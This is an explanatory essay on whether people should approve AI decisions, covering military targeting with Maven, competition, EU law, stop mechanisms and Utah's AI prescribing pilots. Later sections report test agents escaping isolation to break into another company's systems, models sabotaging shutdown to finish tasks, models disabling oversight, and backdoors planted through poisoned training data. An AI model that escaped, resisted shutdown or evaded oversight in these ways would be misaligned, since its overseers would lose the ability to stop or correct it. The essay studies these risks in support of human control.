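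A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 doctors. Half of them saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But the ratings came from three other AI models, so some doctors may have deferred to those models instead.

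Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, although the notes might look equally similar if the doctors had hardly used it.

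### Reluctance to let AI act

Many people say they don't want AI to act by itself. TeamViewer's *Path to the Autonomous Digital Workplace* reports a May 2026 survey of 4,200 managers and employees in ten countries. In it, 61% preferred AI to take no independent action, including 43% who wanted only recommendations and 18% who wanted to make every decision without recommendations. Another 28% were comfortable with AI taking actions they had reviewed and approved. The remaining 11% would let AI act without their approving each action.

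Distrust explains at least part of this. When asked about AI acting without human oversight, 30% of respondents named security as a top concern and 30% named wrong decisions. More than half said one bad experience would significantly reduce their trust in a system.

But in the same survey, 54% were very or completely comfortable with AI automating simple, repetitive tasks without human input, so people who reject independent action in general may accept it for a particular chore. Respondents also check AI's work less thoroughly than their preferences would require, since 72% use some outputs without verifying them. TeamViewer sells workplace software and promotes autonomous systems, so it had little reason to exaggerate outright opposition, though it could benefit from reporting a lack of confidence that it can offer to fix.

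There is less evidence about firms' policies, which can differ from their employees' preferences. The technology news site DIGIT reported that only 26% of the IT leaders surveyed described their departments as at least partly autonomous. ExxonMobil likewise gave two systems less freedom than they could handle. Anthropic at first left auto mode optional for its Enterprise customers, to give their administrators time to review it. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 73% of agents' actions in customers' own programs had a human in the loop in some way, and concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The 73% figure is probably too high, for the same reason as the estimates for simple and complex tasks.

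None of these figures shows that distrust is the main reason firms hold back. Some may keep approval because the law requires human oversight, or because nobody has connected the agent to their older software. Their caution may also fade as rivals automate. DIGIT reports that 99% of the IT leaders would be comfortable delegating at least one task to AI. TeamViewer's *75% of employees use AI daily, but 61% want human oversight* (2026) reports that these leaders expect nearly 40% of digital workplace services to run autonomously by 2030, which would leave people running just over 60%.

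## Competition, speed and the claim that autonomous decisions are unavoidable

A firm that distrusts AI can require a person to approve the AI's actions, but approval takes time. If a rival drops this requirement and wins the firm's customers by acting faster, the firm may have to drop it too. Some writers conclude that people will end up handing over their decisions to AI whether they want to or not.

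### The argument from competition

Sotala and Yampolskiy make this argument about oracles. It has four steps:

1. In some fields, the stakes are high, opponents react to one another and there is little time to act.
2. In those fields, a system that acts by itself responds sooner than one that waits for a person.
3. Whoever responds later tends to lose.
4. The owner of an oracle therefore has a strong reason to let it act, and once one owner does so, the others have little choice but to follow.

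They expect autonomous systems to dominate such fields, including trading, warfare, fraud detection and corporate management. They also argue that someone who is dying or losing a war might reasonably release an AI despite knowing it is dangerous, because even a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain death.

The third step is the easiest to doubt. Responding first helps only if the response is good enough, so a fast system that makes serious mistakes can lose to a slow one. Speed also matters much more in some fields than in others.

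### Trading, missile defence and cyber defence

High-frequency trading fits the argument best. Programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, while a person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a flash of light. If a trader had to approve each order, the price would nearly always change first. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that investors with longer-term aims also benefit from being faster than their competitors. This applies more to carrying out a trade than to deciding on one. A pension fund's board can take weeks to decide to own more government bonds, then have a program buy them in small lots.

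Fast automated trading has also led to large losses. It contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out unintended orders for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $400 million. American exchanges now pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly, which gives people a few minutes to find out what is happening. The pause applies to every trader, so nobody falls behind competitors by waiting. A rule like this can give people time to act in an emergency, even though competition has removed them from decisions about individual orders.

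Missile defence leaves even less time. A rocket detected 20 km away and travelling at 700 metres per second will land in about 29 seconds. If the interceptor needs 15 of those seconds, the crew has 14 to decide. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a Human Rights Watch report on defences whose operators have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

Keeping a person in charge at that speed doesn't necessarily make the system safer. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. But computers make such errors too. In 2003 the computers of American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles, and the batteries shot both down, killing three airmen. Commanders can reduce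 the danger by switching on automatic fire only where they expect rockets and no friendly aircraft.

In cyber defence, the time available depends on when the defender starts. When the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, spread in 2003, the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. In the minute an engineer might have taken to read an alert and approve a response, one infected machine would have become more than 130. Only software could have disconnected the infected machines in time, and a mistaken disconnection is easy to reverse. However, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited six months earlier, so the machines' owners had had time to decide whether to install it.

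Automatic defences can also do more damage than an attack. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Testing the update on a few hundred machines first would probably have exposed the fault, and would have slightly delayed protection for everyone else.

### Maven and the speed of targeting

Choosing what to attack usually allows more time than shooting down a rocket, so it is a harder test of the argument. The American military does much of this work with the Maven Smart System, software built mainly by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the process. Maven combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around possible targets, and analysts can confirm or reject each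 label. The software then ranks the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and a user chooses one and orders the attack.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites Pentagon officials' figures of 13,000 targets in 38 days and a doubling of Maven's users since January. In a US Air Force exercise described in Feffer's *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity*, an AI system was over 100 times faster than people and scored 97% for "tactical viability", compared with their 48%.

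Automation clearly makes targeting faster, but it is much less clear whether the slower side therefore loses. O'Connor reports that the war still had no decisive result after nearly nine months, and that by July the American commander had told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". But the United States had a large technological advantage throughout, so we can't tell from the war what would happen if a country kept slow approval and fought an equally advanced opponent that had dropped it.

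The war in Ukraine is closer to an even contest, and both armies adapt quickly. Yet Ukrainian drone makers interviewed for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) said they leave the final strike to a human operator. One said automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The article also cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%.

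Speed multiplies such errors. Analysts who classify 1,000 objects with 84% accuracy make 160 mistakes. Software that classifies 10,000 in the same time with 60% accuracy makes 4,000, and somebody has to catch them before an attack. Maven has probably improved since then, and the drone makers could lose their reason for keeping an operator if software learned to recognise camouflaged vehicles. For now, even in one of the most competitive settings, they are keeping people involved because people hit more targets.

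### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war in Iran, two American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. By late November the Pentagon had not published its investigation, so most of what is known comes from unnamed officials, who emphasise different causes.

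The earliest detailed account is *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Its sources said that analysts had overlooked public information about the school and changes in satellite images. The site would have been on a list that the military had compiled over decades, so AI wasn't needed to find it. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

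*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, published in September, that added overreliance on Maven to the causes of the strike. American databases still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although by 2017 walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the neighbouring base. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes.

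According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, one of the investigation's main findings was that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people who planned the strike because the two computer systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said that staff had ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's account of staff who wrongly relied on Maven to warn them, unless the alerts were in another program or went to different people.

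Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven may have worked as designed, since the original error was in the military's records. The accounts are mostly compatible. People failed to correct a record, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and other people trusted the recommendation. None of the accounts describes software ordering the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. If so, Minab was a failure of an advisory system whose users didn't check its advice.

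### What a person decides at that speed

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but more time was available for each decision because many people worked in parallel and had prepared much of the list before the war. A better measure is how much human attention each target could receive. If 20 people each work for 12 hours on 1,000 targets, they can spend about 14 minutes of one person's time on each. A staff of 2,000 working the same shift could spend 24 person-hours on each. The smaller team may produce as many targets, but it has far fewer people who might notice that one of them is a school.

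The military had also cut the staff most likely to notice. According to Torpey, the team at US Central Command that worked to prevent civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site.

More time alone would not have helped a reviewer who saw only the database record, which identified the site as military. Approval is a real decision only if the reviewer could learn something that would change it. Here, that information was on the school's website and on Google Maps. At five minutes per site, ten people could have looked up 1,000 sites in a working day of just over eight hours.

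The United States chose when to start the war, and a school building can't move, so taking a day to check beforehand would have put it at very little disadvantage. Once the attack began, there was more reason to hurry, because people and missile launchers can disperse. The lack of time to check this target was mostly a result of the schedule, whereas the argument from competition assumes that lack of time is inherent in war. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) also said that the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to produce targets quickly.

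Moving targets are harder to check. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that American analysts had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, who lost an arm, said he and the two friends who died were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. The commander had soldiers nearby to protect and little time to find out who was in the vehicle, so even a careful person might have made the same decision. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians.

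The human role could shrink further. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that the software can handle everything from the sensor to the weapon once an operator approves the target. In trials, a soldier gave this approval on a phone or tablet. The approval still makes the system non-autonomous in form, but Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned it may not be enough to keep people in control. Palantir's British head says that a human always makes the ultimate decision, though MyJoyOnline quotes him as calling this "the current set-up."

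### A game between two firms

Pressure from rivals can make people stop requiring human approval of AI decisions, even if everybody would be better off keeping it. Suppose two firms sell the same service and each must choose whether to require that approval. The table shows one firm's profit, and the other firm faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
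| Firm keeps approval | 3 | 1 |
| Firm drops approval | 4 | 2 |

If the rival keeps approval, the firm earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops approval, the firm earns 2 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. The firm therefore earns 1 more by dropping approval, whatever the rival does. Both firms drop it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

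A penalty can reverse the result if its expected value exceeds 1, which is what each firm gains by dropping approval. If a regulator fines firms 5 for dropping approval and catches 30% of those that do, the expected penalty is 1.5. Dropping approval then earns 2.5 if the rival keeps it and 0.5 if the rival drops it, so keeping approval is better in both cases. If the regulator catches only 10%, the expected penalty is 0.5 and firms still drop approval.

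The firms might also restrain each other if they compete for long enough. Suppose the rivalry has a 90% chance of continuing after each year, so that it lasts ten years on average. Two firms that keep approval throughout can expect 30 each. A firm that drops it in the first year earns 4 that year, but if its rival responds by dropping approval for good, it can expect only 2 a year for the remaining nine, or 22 in total. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and a firm can stop reading approval requests without changing anything its rival can observe.

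Two examples from Project Maven show how little one company's refusal can achieve. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. In 2026, according to CSIS, Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, though the agreements don't show that those models will control weapons. Such cases encourage the reasoning that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, in which each developer takes a risk because somebody else would otherwise take it first. But the Pentagon wrote the terms for every supplier here, and it could have rewarded restraint instead.

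### When mistakes cost more than delay

The game assumes that dropping approval is profitable, which depends on how many mistakes the AI makes and who pays for them. Suppose a firm without approval also has a 1% chance each year of a mistake that costs it 150, a loss not included in the table. Its expected loss is 1.5, which has the same effect as the larger of the two penalties. Each firm now does better by keeping approval, whatever its rival does, so the dilemma disappears even without a regulator.

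Albergotti points out that a single accident led to the end of Uber's self-driving programme, and another ended the San Francisco taxi service of Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. Both companies were racing competitors and would have done better to go more slowly.

Firms may still misjudge such a risk. With a 1% chance each year, about nine firms in ten would go a decade without the mistake and might conclude that approval had been a waste of money. And if the loss falls on bystanders, the firm's profits stay as they are in the table and it still gains by dropping approval. The people who died in Minab, for example, had no influence over how carefully anyone checked the target list.

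This protection also weakens as AI improves. If better software cut the expected loss from 1.5 to 0.5, dropping approval would become the better choice again. But if the software became so reliable that both firms earned 3.5 without approval, competition would lead them to an outcome both preferred. The dilemma arises at intermediate levels of reliability, when dropping approval gives one firm an advantage but leaves both worse off if both do it.

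### Whether the future is already fixed

Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, makes a much broader claim. Its essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025) holds that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. Under this view, called technological determinism, people can choose when to automate their decisions but not whether to. Mechanize has a commercial interest in the claim, since customers are more likely to buy automation if they think it is coming anyway, but the claim could still be true.

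The best evidence for determinism is that separate inventors often make the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. If Bell had given up, the world would still have had telephones. Likewise, if one company decided not to build capable agents, another probably would. This pattern helps predict what somebody will invent, but it is much weaker evidence about how people will use it. France and Germany had the same physics and similar economic incentives, but France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023.

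People have also held back technologies altogether. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but no one is confirmed to have cloned a person. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for autonomous AI than cloning is, because they give a military advantage, while a country gains almost nothing by cloning people before its rivals do.

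But nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants that inspectors can find, while a company can make an AI system autonomous by changing a setting. Restraint will therefore probably be harder with autonomy than it was with nuclear weapons, though the nuclear case still disproves the claim that rivals always adopt whatever gives them an advantage. Despite their own argument, Sotala and Yampolskiy generally support international regulation of advanced AI. They acknowledge that agreements on nuclear disarmament and climate change have been very difficult, but point out that many technologies have come under international regulation.

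The essay also treats automation as all or nothing, whereas designers choose autonomy feature by feature. Maven can find vehicles, combine records and rank weapons automatically, and still wait for a person to approve the target. After Minab, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to it. The software now flags inconsistent intelligence and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These added automated features give the person who decides better information. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. If he is right, Maven lacked these features before Minab because the military hadn't asked for them. Unger and Narayanan similarly blame incentives and habit for the wider emphasis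 on automation.

### Decisions that nobody is racing to make

For most decisions, a short delay gives competitors no advantage. Suppose the firm with the invoice system pays a clerk €30 an hour to spend two minutes checking each of its 400 monthly invoices. This takes a little over 13 hours a month and costs €400. A rival that drops the check saves that amount, which is unlikely to win it many customers. The check pays for itself if it prevents one unrecoverable overpayment of €13,050 every 32 months.

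Competition can still push companies to drop human approval when the work doesn't require split-second decisions. Dropping approval made the 200-action job in the earlier example six times as fast, so a software company that required approval for every action would probably lose business to one that didn't. The pressure depends on the share of the time spent on approval, so it is strong for jobs with thousands of small steps and weak for a few large decisions, such as whether to release a program.

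The argument from competition is therefore strongest for individual actions that a person is too slow to take, such as intercepting a rocket, updating a share price or isolating an infected computer. Even there, people can decide in advance when the system may act and how much it may risk. The argument is weaker for choosing military targets, where the time available varies from minutes to years. It hardly applies to a judge passing sentence or a hospital choosing a patient's treatment, since a court that takes an extra day loses nothing to other courts. Officials may still hand such decisions to AI to save money or avoid blame, but not because a competitor has forced them to.

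## Rules and agreements that reserve decisions for people

A law that binds every competitor can remove the advantage of dropping human approval, as the fine did in the example of the two firms. But its drafters first have to decide how much autonomy to allow. Two position papers from 2025 each propose a high limit.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build AI agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", the highest level on their scale of autonomy. They considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. They concluded that it would increase both the benefits and the risks for efficiency and helpfulness, but only the risks for privacy, safety and security.

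Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at agents that write their own code. Below the top grade, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block messages to outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around the block in a way nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

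The paper sorts claims drawn from research, marketing and news reports, and doesn't measure how often agents cause harm. Its conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit also fits poorly with its own finding that helpfulness can increase with autonomy. Its definition of full autonomy is also a problem, because ordinary coding agents already write and run new code. If that is enough to make an agent fully autonomous, the proposal would ban popular products, but if agents inside restricted test environments don't count, it would ban very little.

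In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) base their limit on goals rather than code. On their three-level scale, first-level systems achieve objectives that people set, second-level systems also adapt to changes around them, and third-level systems can develop their own objectives. Adewumi and colleagues oppose third-level systems that lack "responsible human oversight", and they reject any time limit on this position.

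They give twelve arguments, ranging from human extinction to job losses. The most relevant is that models in tests have tried to disable their oversight when strongly pushed towards a goal, so a system free to change its goals might also remove the means of correcting it. They also argue that oversight is needed for security, because attackers can plant a hidden fault in a model with fewer than 50 doctored training examples, and without oversight nobody may notice when the fault takes effect.

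One of the weaker arguments relies on OECD figures for AI incidents reported in the media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose above 600 after ChatGPT appeared. By then, far more people were using AI and far more journalists were writing about it, so the figures don't show that any single use became riskier. ChatGPT also didn't choose its own goals, so the figures are little evidence about systems that do.

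Adewumi and colleagues answer six objections. One is that people slow progress down. They reply that removing people would leave them without a meaningful role. That may be true, but it doesn't address how delay harms a patient waiting for a cure. Another objection is that a truly autonomous being would be ethical, because on Kant's account acting autonomously means acting on moral principles. They reply that people are supposed to be autonomous and still start wars. This reply is stronger, since a system that can choose its own goals could choose bad ones.

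Under both papers' proposals, the invoice system could pay every bill without asking for approval. It uses functions that its developer wrote, so Mitchell and colleagues would call it semi-autonomous, and it pursues a goal that the firm set. Adewumi and colleagues say they don't oppose autonomous AI, and they leave the form of oversight to developers and others involved. But if risk grows with every decision people give up, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, that is a reason for caution at every level of autonomy, not only the highest.

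### What European law asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their use. Article 14 covers those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who is creditworthy. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much
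- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

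Article 14 therefore requires much more than a person's presence, but it mostly requires that the overseer be able to act, for example by overriding the system. The overseer doesn't have to approve anything in advance, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. In that case, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive the two-person check for police and border authorities.

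Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing somebody a loan is the standard example. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. This prevents companies from avoiding the rule by having one company calculate the score and another apply it.

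Suppose a bank employee spends ten seconds on each of 1,000 loan applications and accepts the software's recommendation every time. The software could satisfy Article 14 because the employee was able to understand and override it, which is mainly what that article requires. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the bank may still have made 1,000 solely automated decisions, because routine approval doesn't count as a human decision.

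But Article 22 has wide exceptions. A firm may automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A human then gets involved only after the automated decision, and only if the person asks. An applicant who doesn't know that the software misread their salary has no reason to request a review.

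### Approving an action and stopping it

The last item in Article 14's list, the power to stop a system, differs from the power to approve what it does. If the person does nothing, a system that needs approval waits, while one with only a stop button keeps running. In *The Law of Stop*, legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) treats stopping as a separate problem that most law on human oversight neglects.

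In Perez's simplest example, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, and his shirt caught in the steps. Anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button, and it would have worked, but passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and the man died ten days later.

Stopping a system also doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose the invoice system pays the month's 400 bills in one run, at three seconds each, and the clerk notices a wrong payment after five minutes. By then the system has made 100 payments, and the stop button can only prevent the other 300.

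Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine: what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. Article 14 addresses the first question but doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may start again. Another part of the Act requires organisations to suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, but Perez finds similar gaps there.

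AI agents make this harder because several organisations may control different parts of one system. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during testing found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues worked when they wrote their paper. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Hugging Face could protect its own computers but had no way to halt the agents.

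An agent may also resist being shut down. Perez cites experiments on 13 models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial, and a study using more ordinary ones found a rate of about 16%. Perez reasonably concludes that the law should require controls the agent can't alter, such as the power to cancel its passwords or cut its connection. Approval requirements need the same kind of control, because an instruction to ask the clerk first is much weaker than a bank account that won't release money without the clerk's password.

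Perez had two language models classify reports from a public database of AI incidents to see how often anyone stops harmful AI. The models found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 cases. For deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority, while for robots, vehicles and agents, the means were mostly missing. The database probably understates how often people stop AI systems, because a system halted before it does harm may never appear in it.

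Perez also examined 40 laws, policies and company frameworks on AI and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping AI. Governments can still use other laws to stop a model. On 12 June 2026 the American government used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and didn't fully restore access until 1 July. The order halted the models but gave no one a say in what they did once they were running again.

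Stopping a machine doesn't require a person. Perez notes that some aircraft systems can overrule the pilot, and that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and then calls for help. A rule about stopping can therefore make an autonomous system safer without making it less autonomous.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

American states normally allow only licensed people to prescribe drugs. Utah is now testing whether software can do some of the prescribing. In October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne.

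ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of how its software prescribes acne treatment. An adult patient answers a medical questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone. The software rates the acne and, within about 15 minutes, produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and human clinicians take over severe cases and any other kind of medicine.

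| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two of them separately approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

The first stage has to last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious harm to any patient and written permission from the state.

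In the first stage, the system is non-autonomous because it can't prescribe anything until two people agree. In the second stage, a patient may use the wrong cream for a week before a physician sees the case. The patient decides whether to use the cream, but prescription rules exist because patients often can't judge a drug for themselves.

Moving in stages is a sensible way to learn about a system, though the tests for moving on are weaker than they look. A first stage without harm is evidence about the software and two physicians working together, because the physicians would have removed its worst mistakes. Only the second stage tests the software alone. Even if none of 500 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly still be about one in 170, which is alarmingly high for a treatment such as an acne cream.

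The agreement test also depends on physicians reading carefully. If they approved everything, agreement would be 100% and the software would move to the next stage. People who approve long series of requests tend to stop reading them. Having two physicians decide separately helps. The state could also include some deliberately wrong prescriptions and count how many the physicians reject.

By the third stage, mistakes can easily go unnoticed. If the software wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Physicians would learn of some missed mistakes from patients who had side effects, but they might not hear about a cream that merely didn't work.

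The state has kept other forms of control. Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), limits the company to the services in its approved proposal and forbids its terms of use from excluding liability for harm that the software's output causes. The contract also states that Utah is not endorsing the technology. Zach Boyd, director of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told KSL that the company must report each month on how many patients it has served and what happened to them (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

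An earlier pilot suggests that the first stage can last a while. In January 2026 Utah allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

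After five months, every renewal still needed a physician's approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, which would fall short of Nolla's 95%. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, so the state has started an independent review.

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, said of the Doctronic pilot that Utah was in effect "giving something that is not human a medical license". *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Bressman doesn't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. A medical licence ends a period in which someone else checks a doctor's work, and Utah's rule similarly requires human approval only until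 a system performs well enough. Nolla's medical adviser already hopes to extend the service to patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in treating flu and urinary infections.

### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then selects targets itself, since the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review many such weapons before anyone develops or uses them, but the directive exempts some defensive systems that operators supervise, such as those that intercept incoming missiles.

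The directive therefore constrains how the American military buys and uses weapons, but it doesn't require a human in the loop. A person approves each target in Maven because the military currently chooses to use the software that way. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, so the directive is easier to change than a treaty or a statute.

Some researchers want weapons with even fewer restrictions. Adewumi and colleagues cite a moral argument for fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, but object that its author doesn't say whose laws or how anyone could verify that the weapons obey them reliably. Campaigners on the other side ask for "meaningful human control". One proposed definition that Adewumi and colleagues cite includes the power to suspend an attack, which again lets people stop an attack without requiring them to approve it.

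Governments tried to agree on international rules at the November 2026 review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. More than 100 countries wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*, says that countries agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. That article blames Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more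 talks* (2026) also name the United States.

The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. It might make such weapons less acceptable. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too. The treaty would then bind its members but not their strongest rivals.

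### Statements by political leaders

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported finding no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

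Even if the leaders did agree on this, "involved" could mean approving each strike, setting the limits in advance or watching a screen. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement wasn't a treaty either, but it covered only one decision, so it is easier to tell what would break it.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader set of principles called the "Manchester Compact", which the government will pursue while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. His office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It has no agreed text yet, so it is unclear whether oversight would require human approval. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI,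 so Britain has no new legal duty for now.

Statements like these may lead to law, and critics can quote them when a government breaks its word. But a general or a company that ignored them would face no penalty.

### Which rules require a person to decide

A rule requires a non-autonomous system only if nothing may happen until a person has decided. Few of these rules do.

| Rule or statement | Is it binding? | Must a person decide before each action? |
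|---|---|---|
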